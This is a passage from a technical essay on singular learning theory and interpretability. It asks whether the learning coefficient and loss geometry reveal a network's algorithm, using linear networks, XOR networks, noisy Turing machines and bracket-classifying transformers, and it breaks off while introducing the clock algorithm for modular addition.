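Renaming true and false turns one network into the other, but it also changes what the unit represents. Both networks can fairly be described as running the same algorithm, since each detects one combination of inputs and treats it differently from the rest. Even so, an engineer who reads the unit as "both valves open" when it means "both valves shut" has made a serious mistake. This example is open to the objection that the networks perform different tasks, and a researcher would normally know the task. Linear networks show that knowing the task isn't enough to determine what a hidden layer represents.

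### Different hidden layers for one linear function

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute ŷ = W₂W₁x and learn by minimizing squared error. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the product, but it changes the hidden layer from h = W₁x to Qh.

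Suppose the network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and must reproduce an invertible matrix B. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the loss is K = ‖W₂W₁ − B‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference. W₁ is invertible at every solution, so near a solution we can replace the four weights in W₂ with the four entries of G = W₂W₁ − B. This change of coordinates is smooth and invertible, and it turns the loss into ‖G‖². The loss now depends only on the four entries of G, so the four weights in W₁ can vary freely. Every solution therefore has λ = 4/2 = 2 and m = 1.

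The formula in *From Global to Local* also gives λ = 2. In deep linear networks generally, λ is half the codimension of the set of solutions (the dimension of the weight space minus the dimension of that set). Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, call such networks "mildly singular" for this reason. In other networks, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ.

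The hidden layer is W₁x, and W₁ can be any invertible matrix. Let B be the identity, so the network copies its inputs. If W₁ is also the identity, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden states at right angles. If W₁ has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), the same inputs produce (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are about six degrees apart. A readout W₂ with the rows (1, −9) and (0, 10) then restores the inputs exactly. λ is 2 in both networks, but someone comparing hidden states would call the two inputs unrelated in the first network and nearly identical in the second.

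An invertible map of the plane keeps straight lines straight, which limits the possible arrangements. Networks with more inputs allow more arrangements, especially if some input directions are irrelevant to the task. Braun and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which each item is a random vector and the target encodes the item's place in a hierarchy. They found a solution whose hidden states form an elephant when plotted, although the outputs are unchanged.

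They divide the solutions into four overlapping classes. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs.

| Class | What it minimizes besides the training error | Similarities between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity plus readout weights | fixed by the training data |
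| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | fixed by the training data |

In the last two classes, the hidden states can rotate or reflect together, but the similarities between them cannot change. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden states at the minimum-representation-norm solutions. At the minimum-weight-norm solutions, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

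Solutions can even differ in which inputs the hidden layer retains. Suppose the network with two inputs and two hidden units must output (x₁, 0), so x₂ is irrelevant. One solution keeps x₂ in the hidden layer and removes it in the second layer, with W₁ equal to the identity and W₂ = diag(1, 0), the matrix that keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero. Another solution swaps the two matrices, which removes x₂ in the first layer. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, a probe can recover x₂ perfectly from the first network's hidden layer, but the second network's hidden layer contains no information about x₂.

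A symmetry again gives the two solutions the same loss geometry. Replacing W₁ with the transpose of W₂, and W₂ with the transpose of W₁, transposes the product W₂W₁. The target diag(1, 0) equals its transpose, so this swap leaves the loss unchanged at every weight setting. It also preserves distances because it only rearranges the weights. At both solutions, λ = 2, m = 1, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4, 4, 2, 2 and four zeros. The localized posteriors also match. The two solutions share the same data, task and function, so even someone who knows all three cannot tell from these statistics whether the hidden layer contains x₂.

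### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Trained networks often have hidden layers that reflect the structure of their task. Braun and colleagues ask whether robustness to noise could explain this, and the answer depends on where the noise enters.

Noise in the inputs raises the expected loss of a linear network by an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². This amount depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, so all networks with the same map are equally robust to this noise, whatever their hidden layers represent. Good performance on a second data set doesn't constrain the hidden layer either.

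Noise in the weights does constrain what a hidden layer represents. The hidden activity multiplies any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the input weights. If the noise in each layer has a suitable variance, the expected increase in loss is (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/2P plus a constant, where P is the number of training examples. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize this increase, and they all have the same hidden similarities. So a property of the loss in weight space can force the representation to be task-specific.

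This is a strong counterexample to any claim that weight-space measurements carry no information about representations. Estimating λ also involves disturbing the weights at random, so it is surprising at first that λ misses the effect. The single rescaled unit from the discussion of sharpness shows why. With incoming weight a, outgoing weight b and the input as the target, the loss is K = (ab − 1)². λ is 1/2 at every solution, while the Hessian trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) is 2(a² + b²).

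| Solution | Hidden activity | λ | Hessian trace | Mean loss with weight noise of standard deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | x | 1/2 | 4 | 0.0002 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 10x | 1/2 | about 200 | 0.0100 |

The noise in the last column has the same size at both solutions, so it raises the loss more where the loss is steeper. The localized posterior, however, spreads less in steeper directions, so its mean excess loss is close to 1/(2nβ) at either solution, and multiplying by nβ gives about 1/2 for both.

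In practice this cancellation is imperfect. Lau and colleagues note that the volume at a fixed tolerance, unlike λ, depends on coordinates, and so does the pull toward the trained weights. With nβ = 100 and γ = 100, a quadratic approximation gives an estimate of 0.40 at a = 1 and 0.50 at a = 10. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, find that the estimate stays constant when they rescale ReLU units if they precondition the sampler by adjusting its step size for different weights. A difference in estimated λ between two such networks may therefore reflect the sampler's settings.

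Measures that depend on coordinates, such as the Hessian trace, can thus provide information about the hidden layer that λ cannot. But rescaling ReLU units changes these measures without changing the function, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves that such rescaling can raise the largest Hessian eigenvalue without limit at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. These measures also miss some differences between hidden layers. In the task with output (x₁, 0), the trace is 12 for both the early- and the late-discarding network, though it is 8 for the minimum-norm solution, W₁ = W₂ = diag(1, 0). The AND and OR networks also have equal traces, because the sign flip preserves every Hessian eigenvalue.

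### Which solutions training reaches

These results describe all the solutions that exist, but training may reach only a few of them. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that such networks have arbitrarily sharp solutions, but that training favours flatter ones. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, leads two deep linear networks of a certain type to the same representation up to a rotation, even if they have different widths and depths and learn from different data. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss don't have this property, and the proof suggests at least six ways this property can fail.

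If results like these extend to practical networks, someone who knew the data and the training method could predict a good deal about the hidden layer. But they would be relying on knowledge of how training selects among solutions. In the task with an invertible target, knowing λ would not improve the prediction, because every solution has λ = 2.

Experiments with nonlinear networks show that similarity in weights and similarity in internal activity can move in opposite directions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which update a hidden state at each time step, on four tasks. One task was to remember the last nonzero signal on each of several channels. As they increased the number of channels, the hidden states of independently trained networks evolved in more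 similar ways, but the weights grew further apart, even after the researchers matched up the units as well as possible. Larger networks and regularization made both the hidden-state dynamics and the weights more alike. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between solutions, not the shape of the loss around them, so the finding bears on λ only indirectly.

### Nonlinear networks and XOR

Nonlinear networks don't permit a free choice of Q, because an arbitrary mixture of hidden units usually can't pass through the activation function unchanged. They have other freedoms instead. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, examine networks with one hidden layer and a long list of weight changes that preserve the function on every possible input. They prove that all of these changes affect the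 hidden layer through combinations of three operations and their inverses:

- *Addition* introduces units whose contributions to the output are zero or cancel out.
- *Duplication* replaces a unit with several copies that share its outgoing weight.
- *Scaling* multiplies a unit's activity by a constant and divides its outgoing weight by the same constant.

The similarities between hidden states have an essential part, which comes from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, which comes from other features. In a wide enough network, the auxiliary part can dominate. For ten inputs, none of which is a weighted average or other affine combination of the rest, 44 more ReLU units than the function requires are enough to bring the correlation between the hidden similarities and any target pattern of similarities arbitrarily close to +1 or −1. These limits are the same for every function.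 The list of weight changes may be incomplete, in which case the true freedom is greater.

Braun and colleagues had already produced an extreme case with a ReLU network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also added, duplicated or rescaled units in ways that preserve the function exactly. Each of these changes made the test error rise faster under weight noise, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. This agrees with the result for linear networks.

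A wide network isn't necessary for hidden layers to differ. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units each on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹², and they formed six types. Three types use only the difference x₂ − x₁, and the other three use only the sum x₁ + x₂. The simplest of each kind, up to an overall scale, compute

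(|x₂ − x₁| − 1)/√2 and (1 − |x₁ + x₂|)/√2.

Both networks classify all four inputs correctly, but each hidden layer encodes a distinction that the other does not. In the difference network, both hidden units are zero when the inputs are equal. When the inputs differ, the active unit shows which input is true. In the sum network, both hidden units are zero when the inputs differ. When the inputs are equal, the active unit shows whether they are both true or both false.

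The sign-flip argument applies here too, although Theiss and colleagues do not make it. Negating x₁ reverses the answer to XOR. If we flip the signs of the weights from x₁, the readout weights and the output bias, the difference network becomes the sum network. This flip leaves the loss on XOR unchanged whatever the weights are, so the two solutions have the same loss geometry on the same task. The random starting weights and the optimizer treat positive and negative signs alike, so training is equally likely to produce either hidden layer. The training counts fit this symmetry, with 83 networks ending as the first type and 88 as the second. The flip and the negation of both inputs relate the other four types to one another, with counts of 25, 32, 34 and 34.

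The two networks also behave differently outside the training data. At the input (0, 0), which never occurs in training, the difference network outputs about −0.71 and the sum network about +0.71, so they assign it to opposite classes. No statistic based only on the shape of the training loss could predict which class each network chooses.

### When a minimum norm fixes the hidden layer

Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights can remove much of this freedom. If a ReLU unit has incoming weights of length p and outgoing weights of length q, its contribution to the function fixes the product pq but not p or q separately. For a given product, p² + q² is smallest when p and q are equal, which fixes the strength of the unit's activity. Auxiliary units with nonzero weights add to the total without helping to compute the function, so minimizing the total removes them.

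One ambiguity can remain because a ReLU unit and its mirror image, which has the incoming weights and bias negated, bend the function along the same line and differ only by a linear term. The network can divide a bend between the two as long as the linear terms add up correctly. The minimum-norm representation is unique if such a division exists at the available width and the combinations of direction and readout for the different bends are linearly independent. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions, so each one's function has its own unique minimum-norm geometry at any network width.

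The difference and sum networks have the same norm, however, because the sign flip that turns one into the other leaves the size of every weight unchanged, yet they compute different functions away from the four training inputs. A researcher who knew that training had found the weights with the smallest possible norm would still have to look at the activations, or at the weights themselves, to learn which distinction the hidden layer makes.

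### Adding units can change λ

The three operations that reshape a hidden layer don't all affect λ in the same way. λ is guaranteed to stay constant only under smooth, invertible changes of the weights. Scaling a ReLU unit is such a change, but adding or duplicating a unit isn't, because it changes the number of weights.

In the linear task with output (x₁, 0), adding a hidden unit can change λ even though the function stays the same. A network with one hidden unit has four weights. Rescaling the unit leaves the function unchanged, so one direction in weight space is free and the other three are constrained, which gives λ = 3/2. With two hidden units, λ is 2 at every solution, although the function needs only one unit. An extra unit doesn't always raise λ. If a ReLU unit never fires on the data, small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss, and adding it leaves λ unchanged.

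A higher λ may therefore be evidence of an idle unit, but we can't tell from λ what that unit responds to. Suppose the first hidden unit in the two-unit network carries x₁ and produces the output, while the second has outgoing weights of zero. Then λ is 2 whatever combination cx₁ + qx₂ the second unit computes, including x₂ alone or another copy of x₁.

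## The case that the geometry of the loss does record the algorithm

Two networks can have the same loss geometry and different internals, but the geometry may still often reflect the algorithm. Murfet and Troiani make the strongest argument that it does, and call their position structural Bayesianism. They argue that the Bayesian posterior favours programs "that not only predict well but predict properly". Each weight is a small part of the procedure that produces a prediction. If changing one part makes no difference, or a change elsewhere can compensate for it, the loss is flat in some direction. The pattern of flat directions therefore reflects how the parts work together. Since the posterior puts more probability on flatter solutions, it can favour one algorithm over another that makes identical predictions.

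In episode 31 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), Murfet gave the intuition that different kinds of solutions have different kinds of degeneracy, but acknowledged that the link from this Bayesian theory to gradient descent remains unproved. Murfet and Troiani work with computer programs instead of networks, because a program's algorithm is written down and we can compare it with the geometry.

### Making a program continuous

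Their programs are Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table of rules. For each combination of symbol and state, a rule gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. A universal machine can run any such program by looking up the program's rules on a separate tape.

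A table of rules can't be changed by small amounts, so on its own it has no geometry to study. Murfet and Troiani make small changes possible by letting the universal machine misread the rules. For example, it might read "accept" as "reject" with a small probability w. With three symbols and two states there are six rules, and each rule has two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves. That makes 6 × 5 = 30 error probabilities, so each noisy program is a point in a 30-dimensional space. The original program is the point where all 30 are zero, which is a corner of the space because probabilities can't be negative.

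The loss measures how far the noisy program's answers are from the correct ones. Near a correct program it behaves like

H(w) = E[p(wrong | x, w)²],

the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs x. More precisely, the excess loss and H each stay below a constant multiple of the other, so they have the same λ, and their Hessians are flat in the same directions.

### Error syndromes and the Hessian

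The universal machine reads the same entry many times in one run, and each reading can go wrong independently. An error syndrome is a record of which readings went wrong and what the machine read instead. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of syndromes with exactly one error, of type i, that make the answer to x wrong.

If the error probabilities are small, two errors in one run are much rarer than one. The probability of a wrong answer is then approximately the sum of gᵢ(x)wᵢ over all the error types. Squaring this sum and averaging over the inputs gives

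H(w) ≈ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[gᵢgⱼ].

The Hessian entry for i and j is the second derivative of this expression, 2E[gᵢgⱼ]. It is large if the same inputs are sensitive to both errors and zero if no input is. The rank of the Hessian, which is the number of curved directions, equals the number of linearly independent functions among the gᵢ. Higher derivatives of H depend in the same way on syndromes with several errors.

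These formulas let Murfet and Troiani connect the Hessian to a recognizable feature of programs. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two kinds and then handles each kind with its own set of rules. An error in one set can't affect inputs that the other set handles, so gᵢgⱼ is zero whenever i and j belong to different sets. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros in the entries that pair the two sets. This block is visible only in the individual entries of the matrix, and λ does not retain it. Susceptibilities apply a similar idea, input by input, to neural networks.

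### A machine that detects the letter A

Murfet and Troiani work out the Hessian for a small machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first letter. If it reads a B, it moves right. If it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. They run it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely.

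Of the 30 possible errors, 24 never change the answer by themselves. Many of them affect rules that the machine doesn't use on these strings. The table lists the other six, with the number of single-error syndromes that spoil each string.

| Rule | Error | Strings spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| A, in state "accept" | switches to "reject" | A (1), AB (1), AA (1) |
| A, in state "reject" | remains in "reject" | BA (1) |
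| B, in state "reject" | switches to "accept" | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| B, in state "reject" | stays instead of moving right | BA (2) |
| B, in state "reject" | moves left instead of right | BA (1) |
| Blank, in state "reject" | switches to "accept" | B (1) |

Three of these errors spoil only BA, so their effects are proportional. If the probability of staying on the B rises by δ and the probability of failing to accept the A falls by 2δ, the effects on BA cancel. The error of moving left can be offset in a similar way. These two trade-offs reduce the six patterns to four independent ones, so the Hessian has rank 4. The remaining 26 directions are flat to second order.

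The algorithm explains the number four. The machine stops once it finds an A, so it never reads the second letter of AB or AA. It treats A, AB and AA identically, so every error in the table has the same effect on all three. The six strings therefore form four groups, which allow at most four independent patterns.

We can test this explanation by changing one entry, so that the machine moves right after finding an A. It still gives the correct answer for all six strings, but in the second step it now uses a different rule for each string. Misreading the new state in the rule for AB spoils only the answer for AB, and the same is true of the rules for A and AA. The Hessian's rank rises to 6. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different geometries, and here the difference corresponds to a difference in how the programs run.

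Murfet and Troiani also describe another machine for the same task, which an automated search found. It erases the letters it reads and moves left after finding an A. They compare it with the original on only one error, failing to accept an A, and find the same curvature, 1/3. If we apply their counting rules to the other 29 errors, the two machines give almost the same results. Both have 24 harmless errors and a Hessian of rank 4.

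| After finding an A, the machine | Errors that matter singly | Rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| stays on it | 6 | 4 |
| erases it and moves left | 6 | 4 |
| moves right | 8 | 6 |

The last row and most of the row above it come from this counting, not from a published paper. The rank depends on whether the machine moves to the next letter but not on whether it erases what it has read. Most programmers would probably consider the erasing machine the odd one out, since the other two differ in a single entry. Someone who knew only that the rank was 4 could not tell which of the two machines had produced it.

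The two trade-offs also matter less than they seem to. They require lowering an error probability that is already zero, which Murfet and Troiani note would leave the space of noisy programs. Within that space, errors can add up but never cancel. If only the six errors that matter can occur, all six probabilities must stay below roughly √ε to keep the loss below ε. The volume therefore shrinks as ε³, so λ is 3, whereas a Hessian of rank 4 would give 2.

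### Why a longer program can count as simpler

Unused entries lower λ, which fits the common description of the Bayesian preference for low λ as a preference for short programs. But error correction also lowers λ, and it usually makes a program longer or slower.

Suppose a program gives the right answer despite any C misreadings of an entry. A wrong answer then needs at least C + 1 errors, so its probability is at most proportional to w^(C+1), and the loss is at most proportional to w^(2(C+1)). The loss stays below ε as long as w is below about ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The entry therefore adds at most 1/(2(C+1)) to λ. An ordinary entry with one possible error adds 1/2, while one that tolerates a single misreading adds at most 1/4, as the earlier informal note *Simple versus Short* points out. Murfet and Troiani extend this to a whole set of errors. If only d kinds of error can occur and the program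 survives any C of them, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

*Simple versus Short* suggests running a program several times and taking a majority vote. Suppose a program has 20 possible errors, all of which matter, so that λ = 10. Running it three times makes any single one of these errors harmless, which reduces their contribution to at most 5. Nothing corrects errors in the rules that count the votes, so six possible errors there would add at most 3. The longer program then has λ of at most 8 and counts as simpler than the original. With ten or more possible errors in the vote counting, this argument would no longer guarantee an advantage.

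In Murfet and Troiani's setup, a program can't correct an error in the last state it writes, because no step follows. Their bound is therefore limited to a chosen set of allowed errors, and they make no claim about λ when every entry can go wrong. For the letter-A machine, the 24 harmless errors are such a set, and the bound is 24/4 = 6 instead of 12. These errors are harmless only one at a time. On the input A, for example, the machine wrongly rejects if it writes a B over the A and then also misreads the rule for B in the state "accept".

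Whether neural networks have a similar preference is unknown. *Simple versus Short* proposes "backup heads" in transformers as a possible case of error correction.

### Dependence on the universal machine

The geometry belongs to a program together with the universal machine that runs it, as Murfet and Troiani point out, and they doubt that any geometry belongs to the program alone. They describe a universal machine that detects part of a program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the computation. The skipped part could have an elaborate structure, but none of it would appear in the geometry. The universal machine's own operation can also be encoded in several ways, which could give different geometries.

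Even λ depends on a technical choice. Murfet and Troiani mix a small fixed chance of error into both the correct answers and the program's answers. Without this added error, the loss near a correct program would be proportional to the probability of a wrong answer rather than to the square of that probability. The program's λ would double, and the formula for the Hessian would no longer apply.

Murfet and Troiani expect many smooth versions of a universal machine to connect λ with program length, because unused entries often produce flat directions. But they think the geometry of most of these versions would have no deeper relation to the algorithm. Their own version has one because they designed it so that every small movement in the space is a misreading of an instruction.

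This makes it harder to extend the argument to neural networks. A network's architecture fixes its weight space, so there is no universal machine to choose. But designers choose architectures for performance, with no guarantee that a small change in a weight corresponds to a meaningful change in the algorithm. Murfet and Troiani offer the extension as a hypothesis. The copying network rules out the strongest form of that hypothesis, because the network's direct and two-step solutions have exactly the same local geometry.

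Another limitation is that the theory's predictions are exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the errors could be very large in networks with many parameters, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters.

Murfet and Troiani leave open whether everything in the geometry has a computational meaning. For H it does in a formal sense, because every coefficient in H's expansion comes from counts of error syndromes. They suspect this answer is too strong, but nobody has a general definition of a program's internal structure to check it against.

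### Skalse's criticism and the replies

A similar dispute concerns the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objected to using the theory to explain why neural networks generalize well, arguing that it provides too little information about this map. Skalse's example was a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. It meets the theory's assumptions but, according to Skalse, would generalize badly because it doesn't favour simple polynomials.

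One reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* was unsure which polynomials have the lower λ in this learner, but accepted the general point that one could build a model in which the constant function 0 has a higher λ than x². As with Lau and colleagues' lookup table, λ depends on the parameterization. The reply described it as how much it takes, in a particular model, to refine parameters that are already almost right. Skalse agreed and called it a "type error" to say that a function has a low λ, because a function's λ can be high in one architecture and low in another.

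Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied that λ does depend on the map, as well as on the data and the prior. That is correct, but the theorems hold for a very broad class of maps, so we can't use them to work out which functions will have low λ in a neural network. Skalse thought that low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, but that this depends on facts about networks that the theorems don't include.

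Likewise, "this algorithm has a low λ" is incomplete without the architecture or universal machine that implements the algorithm. The letter-A machines show that, within one implementation, a difference in geometry can reflect a difference in what the programs do, but comparing values of λ across implementations could be misleading.

A theorem does connect λ with program length, but in one direction only. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider the probability M that a universal machine fed with random bits will output a given set of data. This probability is high if the data have short descriptions. For data X from a source that satisfies the theory's conditions, and for any model that a computer can evaluate to any required accuracy, they prove that

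−log M(X) ≤ F + a bounded term,

where F is the model's free energy, which rises with λ. The bounded term includes the length of a description of the model itself. If some model fits the data well with a low λ, the data must therefore have a fairly short description. The converse doesn't follow, because data for which one model has a high λ may have a much shorter description through a different program. The theorem also concerns descriptions of the data, so it does not identify the algorithm that a trained network uses to predict them.

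## Experiments on tasks that two known algorithms solve equally well

Unlike a Turing machine, a trained network doesn't come with its rules written down. Researchers can partly get around this by choosing a task that two known algorithms solve, training many networks on it, and sorting them by the algorithm they appear to use. If λ reflects which algorithm a network uses, it should differ between the groups. Two such tasks are classifying strings of brackets and adding numbers as on a clock face.

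### Two rules for judging brackets

A string of brackets such as `(()())` is correctly nested if every bracket has a partner and no closing bracket comes before its opening one. Every correctly nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but so do some incorrect strings, such as `())(`, whose third bracket closes nothing. A network that classifies strings as correct or incorrect could therefore check the nesting or merely compare the two counts.

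In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on data that fits both rules equally well. Half of the training strings were correctly nested, which both rules accept, and the other half had unequal counts, which both reject. The researchers left out every string with equal counts and faulty nesting, and kept 1,000 of them for a test. The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Each combination had 15 random variations. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training source.

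The networks disagreed on the omitted strings. Li and colleagues count an answer as right if it follows the nesting rule, so a perfect counting network scores 0% and a perfect nesting network scores 100%. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had a single layer. Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three of them scored 100%. A plot of the networks by their answers to individual strings showed a counting cluster and a nesting cluster. Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following differs in kind rather than degree, although the three-layer networks' scores ranged widely.

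The plot also showed a small third cluster of eighteen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, that accepted an omitted string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on the training strings, because it accepts half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks retain a circuit from early in training and suppress it only on the training strings. Whatever the cause, we can't always infer the procedure a network uses on the training strings from its answers to the omitted ones. The labels "counting" and "nesting" describe the function a network computes on the omitted strings, and more than one algorithm could compute that function.

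### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its activations on ordinary training strings. They examined how strongly each attention head attends to each bracket at the end of the string, where the network makes its decision. A position is a violation if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. They call a head hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions, it attends either more to every violation than to any other position or less to every violation than to any other position.

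Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the omitted strings. Only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head, so the test missed about a third of them. Li and colleagues also compared predictors on networks they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

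| Predictor | Depth and weight decay seen before | Depth and weight decay not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training recipe was the best predictor when it was familiar. Attention patterns were more useful for unfamiliar recipes, from which the researchers could infer almost nothing.

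An attention head can predict that a network will apply the nesting rule without helping it do so. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and measured the scores again. Some hierarchical heads always favour violations, and networks with these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule to the omitted strings. Other hierarchical heads favour violations only when the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones. Networks with these heads became better at applying the rule, although both kinds of head predict its use about equally well. The same ablation lowered accuracy on training strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ablation study that used only those strings would have missed both effects.

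*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives another reason for caution. It describes transformers that learned to copy strings of brackets. Some of their heads attended neatly to closing brackets, even though a transformer can copy through connections that bypass attention.

### Learning coefficients on three versions of the data

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet studied λ in some of the same bracket networks. Both rules fit the bracket data perfectly, so the free energy formula implies that the posterior gives more probability to the rule with the lower λ. If some strings raise λ for only one rule, adding them to the training data should make new networks more likely to learn the other rule.

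To find such strings, Wang and Murfet estimated how much each of 1,024 training strings would raise or lower λ if it had more weight in the data. They compared the three networks with the highest scores on the omitted strings, all about 91%, with the three that had the lowest, between 0% and 11%. The incorrect strings with the largest differences were of two recognizable types:

- *Almost nested* strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. They were expected to raise λ for nesting networks.
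- *Almost equal* strings have counts that differ by two, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones, as in `))()`. They were expected to raise λ for counting networks.

Wang and Murfet then built two new data sets. In one, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings with almost nested ones. In the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added 76,000 almost equal ones, counting repeats. The two rules still agreed on every string. Wang and Murfet estimated λ for 15 existing three-layer networks on each version of the data, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

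| Data | λ of the existing networks, compared with the original data | Mean score of the new networks on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | much higher for nesting networks, nearly unchanged for counting networks | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | lower for all, especially nesting networks | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings worked as intended, and all 100 new networks became counting networks. The almost equal strings were meant to raise λ for counting networks, but they lowered it everywhere. They lowered it most for nesting networks, which still favoured the nesting rule, and more of the new networks followed that rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the data changed too much for their method, which assumes very small changes. Another possible cause is that the 15 networks were trained on the original data, so their weights may not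 have been at a minimum of the new loss, which could lower the estimates.

Structural Bayesianism would gain more support if λ on the original data separated the two groups. *Patterning* plots the 15 coefficients without giving their values, and its text describes only how they change between data sets. Those changes are evidence that the two kinds of network respond differently to a change in the data, but the paper does not claim that λ on the original data can tell the two kinds apart. Even a clean separation would not have told Wang and Murfet which group checks nesting. They knew this from the networks' answers to the omitted strings, which they also used to choose the networks they compared.

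The retraining results are strong evidence that the added strings affect which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that λ explains the effect. Strings that are hard for a nesting network might also make gradient descent slower to reach the nesting rule, whichever rule has the higher posterior probability.

### Which inputs occur and how often

The loss is an average over data, so a network has no λ until someone specifies the data. However, the exact λ and its estimates depend on the data in different ways, as a short argument from the definition shows. (The argument and the example that follows do not come from a published paper.)

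Suppose a network fits every string as well as possible, so that no small change in its weights lowers the loss on any string. The excess loss is then a weighted sum of nonnegative terms. If we make some strings ten times as common and keep the other weights in the sum fixed, the excess loss rises at most tenfold and never falls. The volume V(ε) therefore keeps the same exponent. For such a network, λ depends on which strings can occur but not on how often they do.

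Almost nested strings can already occur in the original data, but they make up only about 500 of 100,000 random strings. If the networks had fitted every string perfectly, their exact λ on the data distribution would have been the same before and after the change. The estimates can still rise because the sampler works at a finite tolerance, so rare strings barely constrain it.

For example, suppose that only the almost nested strings constrain some direction v in weight space, and that moving a distance v raises the loss on each of them by 100v². Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500. With these settings and a share q of almost nested strings, the direction adds

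100nβq / (200nβq + γ)

to the estimate. Almost nested strings made up about 0.25% of the original data and 18.5% of the modified data. The direction therefore adds about 0.05 to the first estimate and 0.44 to the second, although its exact contribution to λ is 1/2 in both cases. Real networks don't fit every string perfectly, so this can't be the whole explanation. It does show that a rise in the estimate need not mean a rise in the exact coefficient.

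Frequency may also explain why counting networks hardly responded to the new strings. An almost nested string is difficult for a counting network only because its counts of opening and closing brackets are close, and close counts are common. In about a third of random 20-bracket strings, the counts differ by exactly two. The original data may therefore already constrain a counting network as tightly as the new strings do.

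If the data included `())(`, labelled incorrect, counting networks would get it wrong, and their loss would be higher than that of the nesting networks. Without such strings, λ can differ between the rules only if the networks that follow them are sensitive to different weight changes on strings where the rules agree. The two XOR networks were equally sensitive because flipping signs turns one into the other. No such symmetry relates nesting to counting, so λ could differ, but the theory does not guarantee that it will.

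### The clock and the pizza

A researcher can distinguish the two bracket rules by testing strings on which they disagree. This does not work for modular addition, because different algorithms can give the right answer for every pair of numbers. The task is to add a and b and keep the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this task with p = 59 and concluded that the networks used at least two different algorithms.

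Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p for some whole number k.

The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. To do so it must multiply coordinates, because

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

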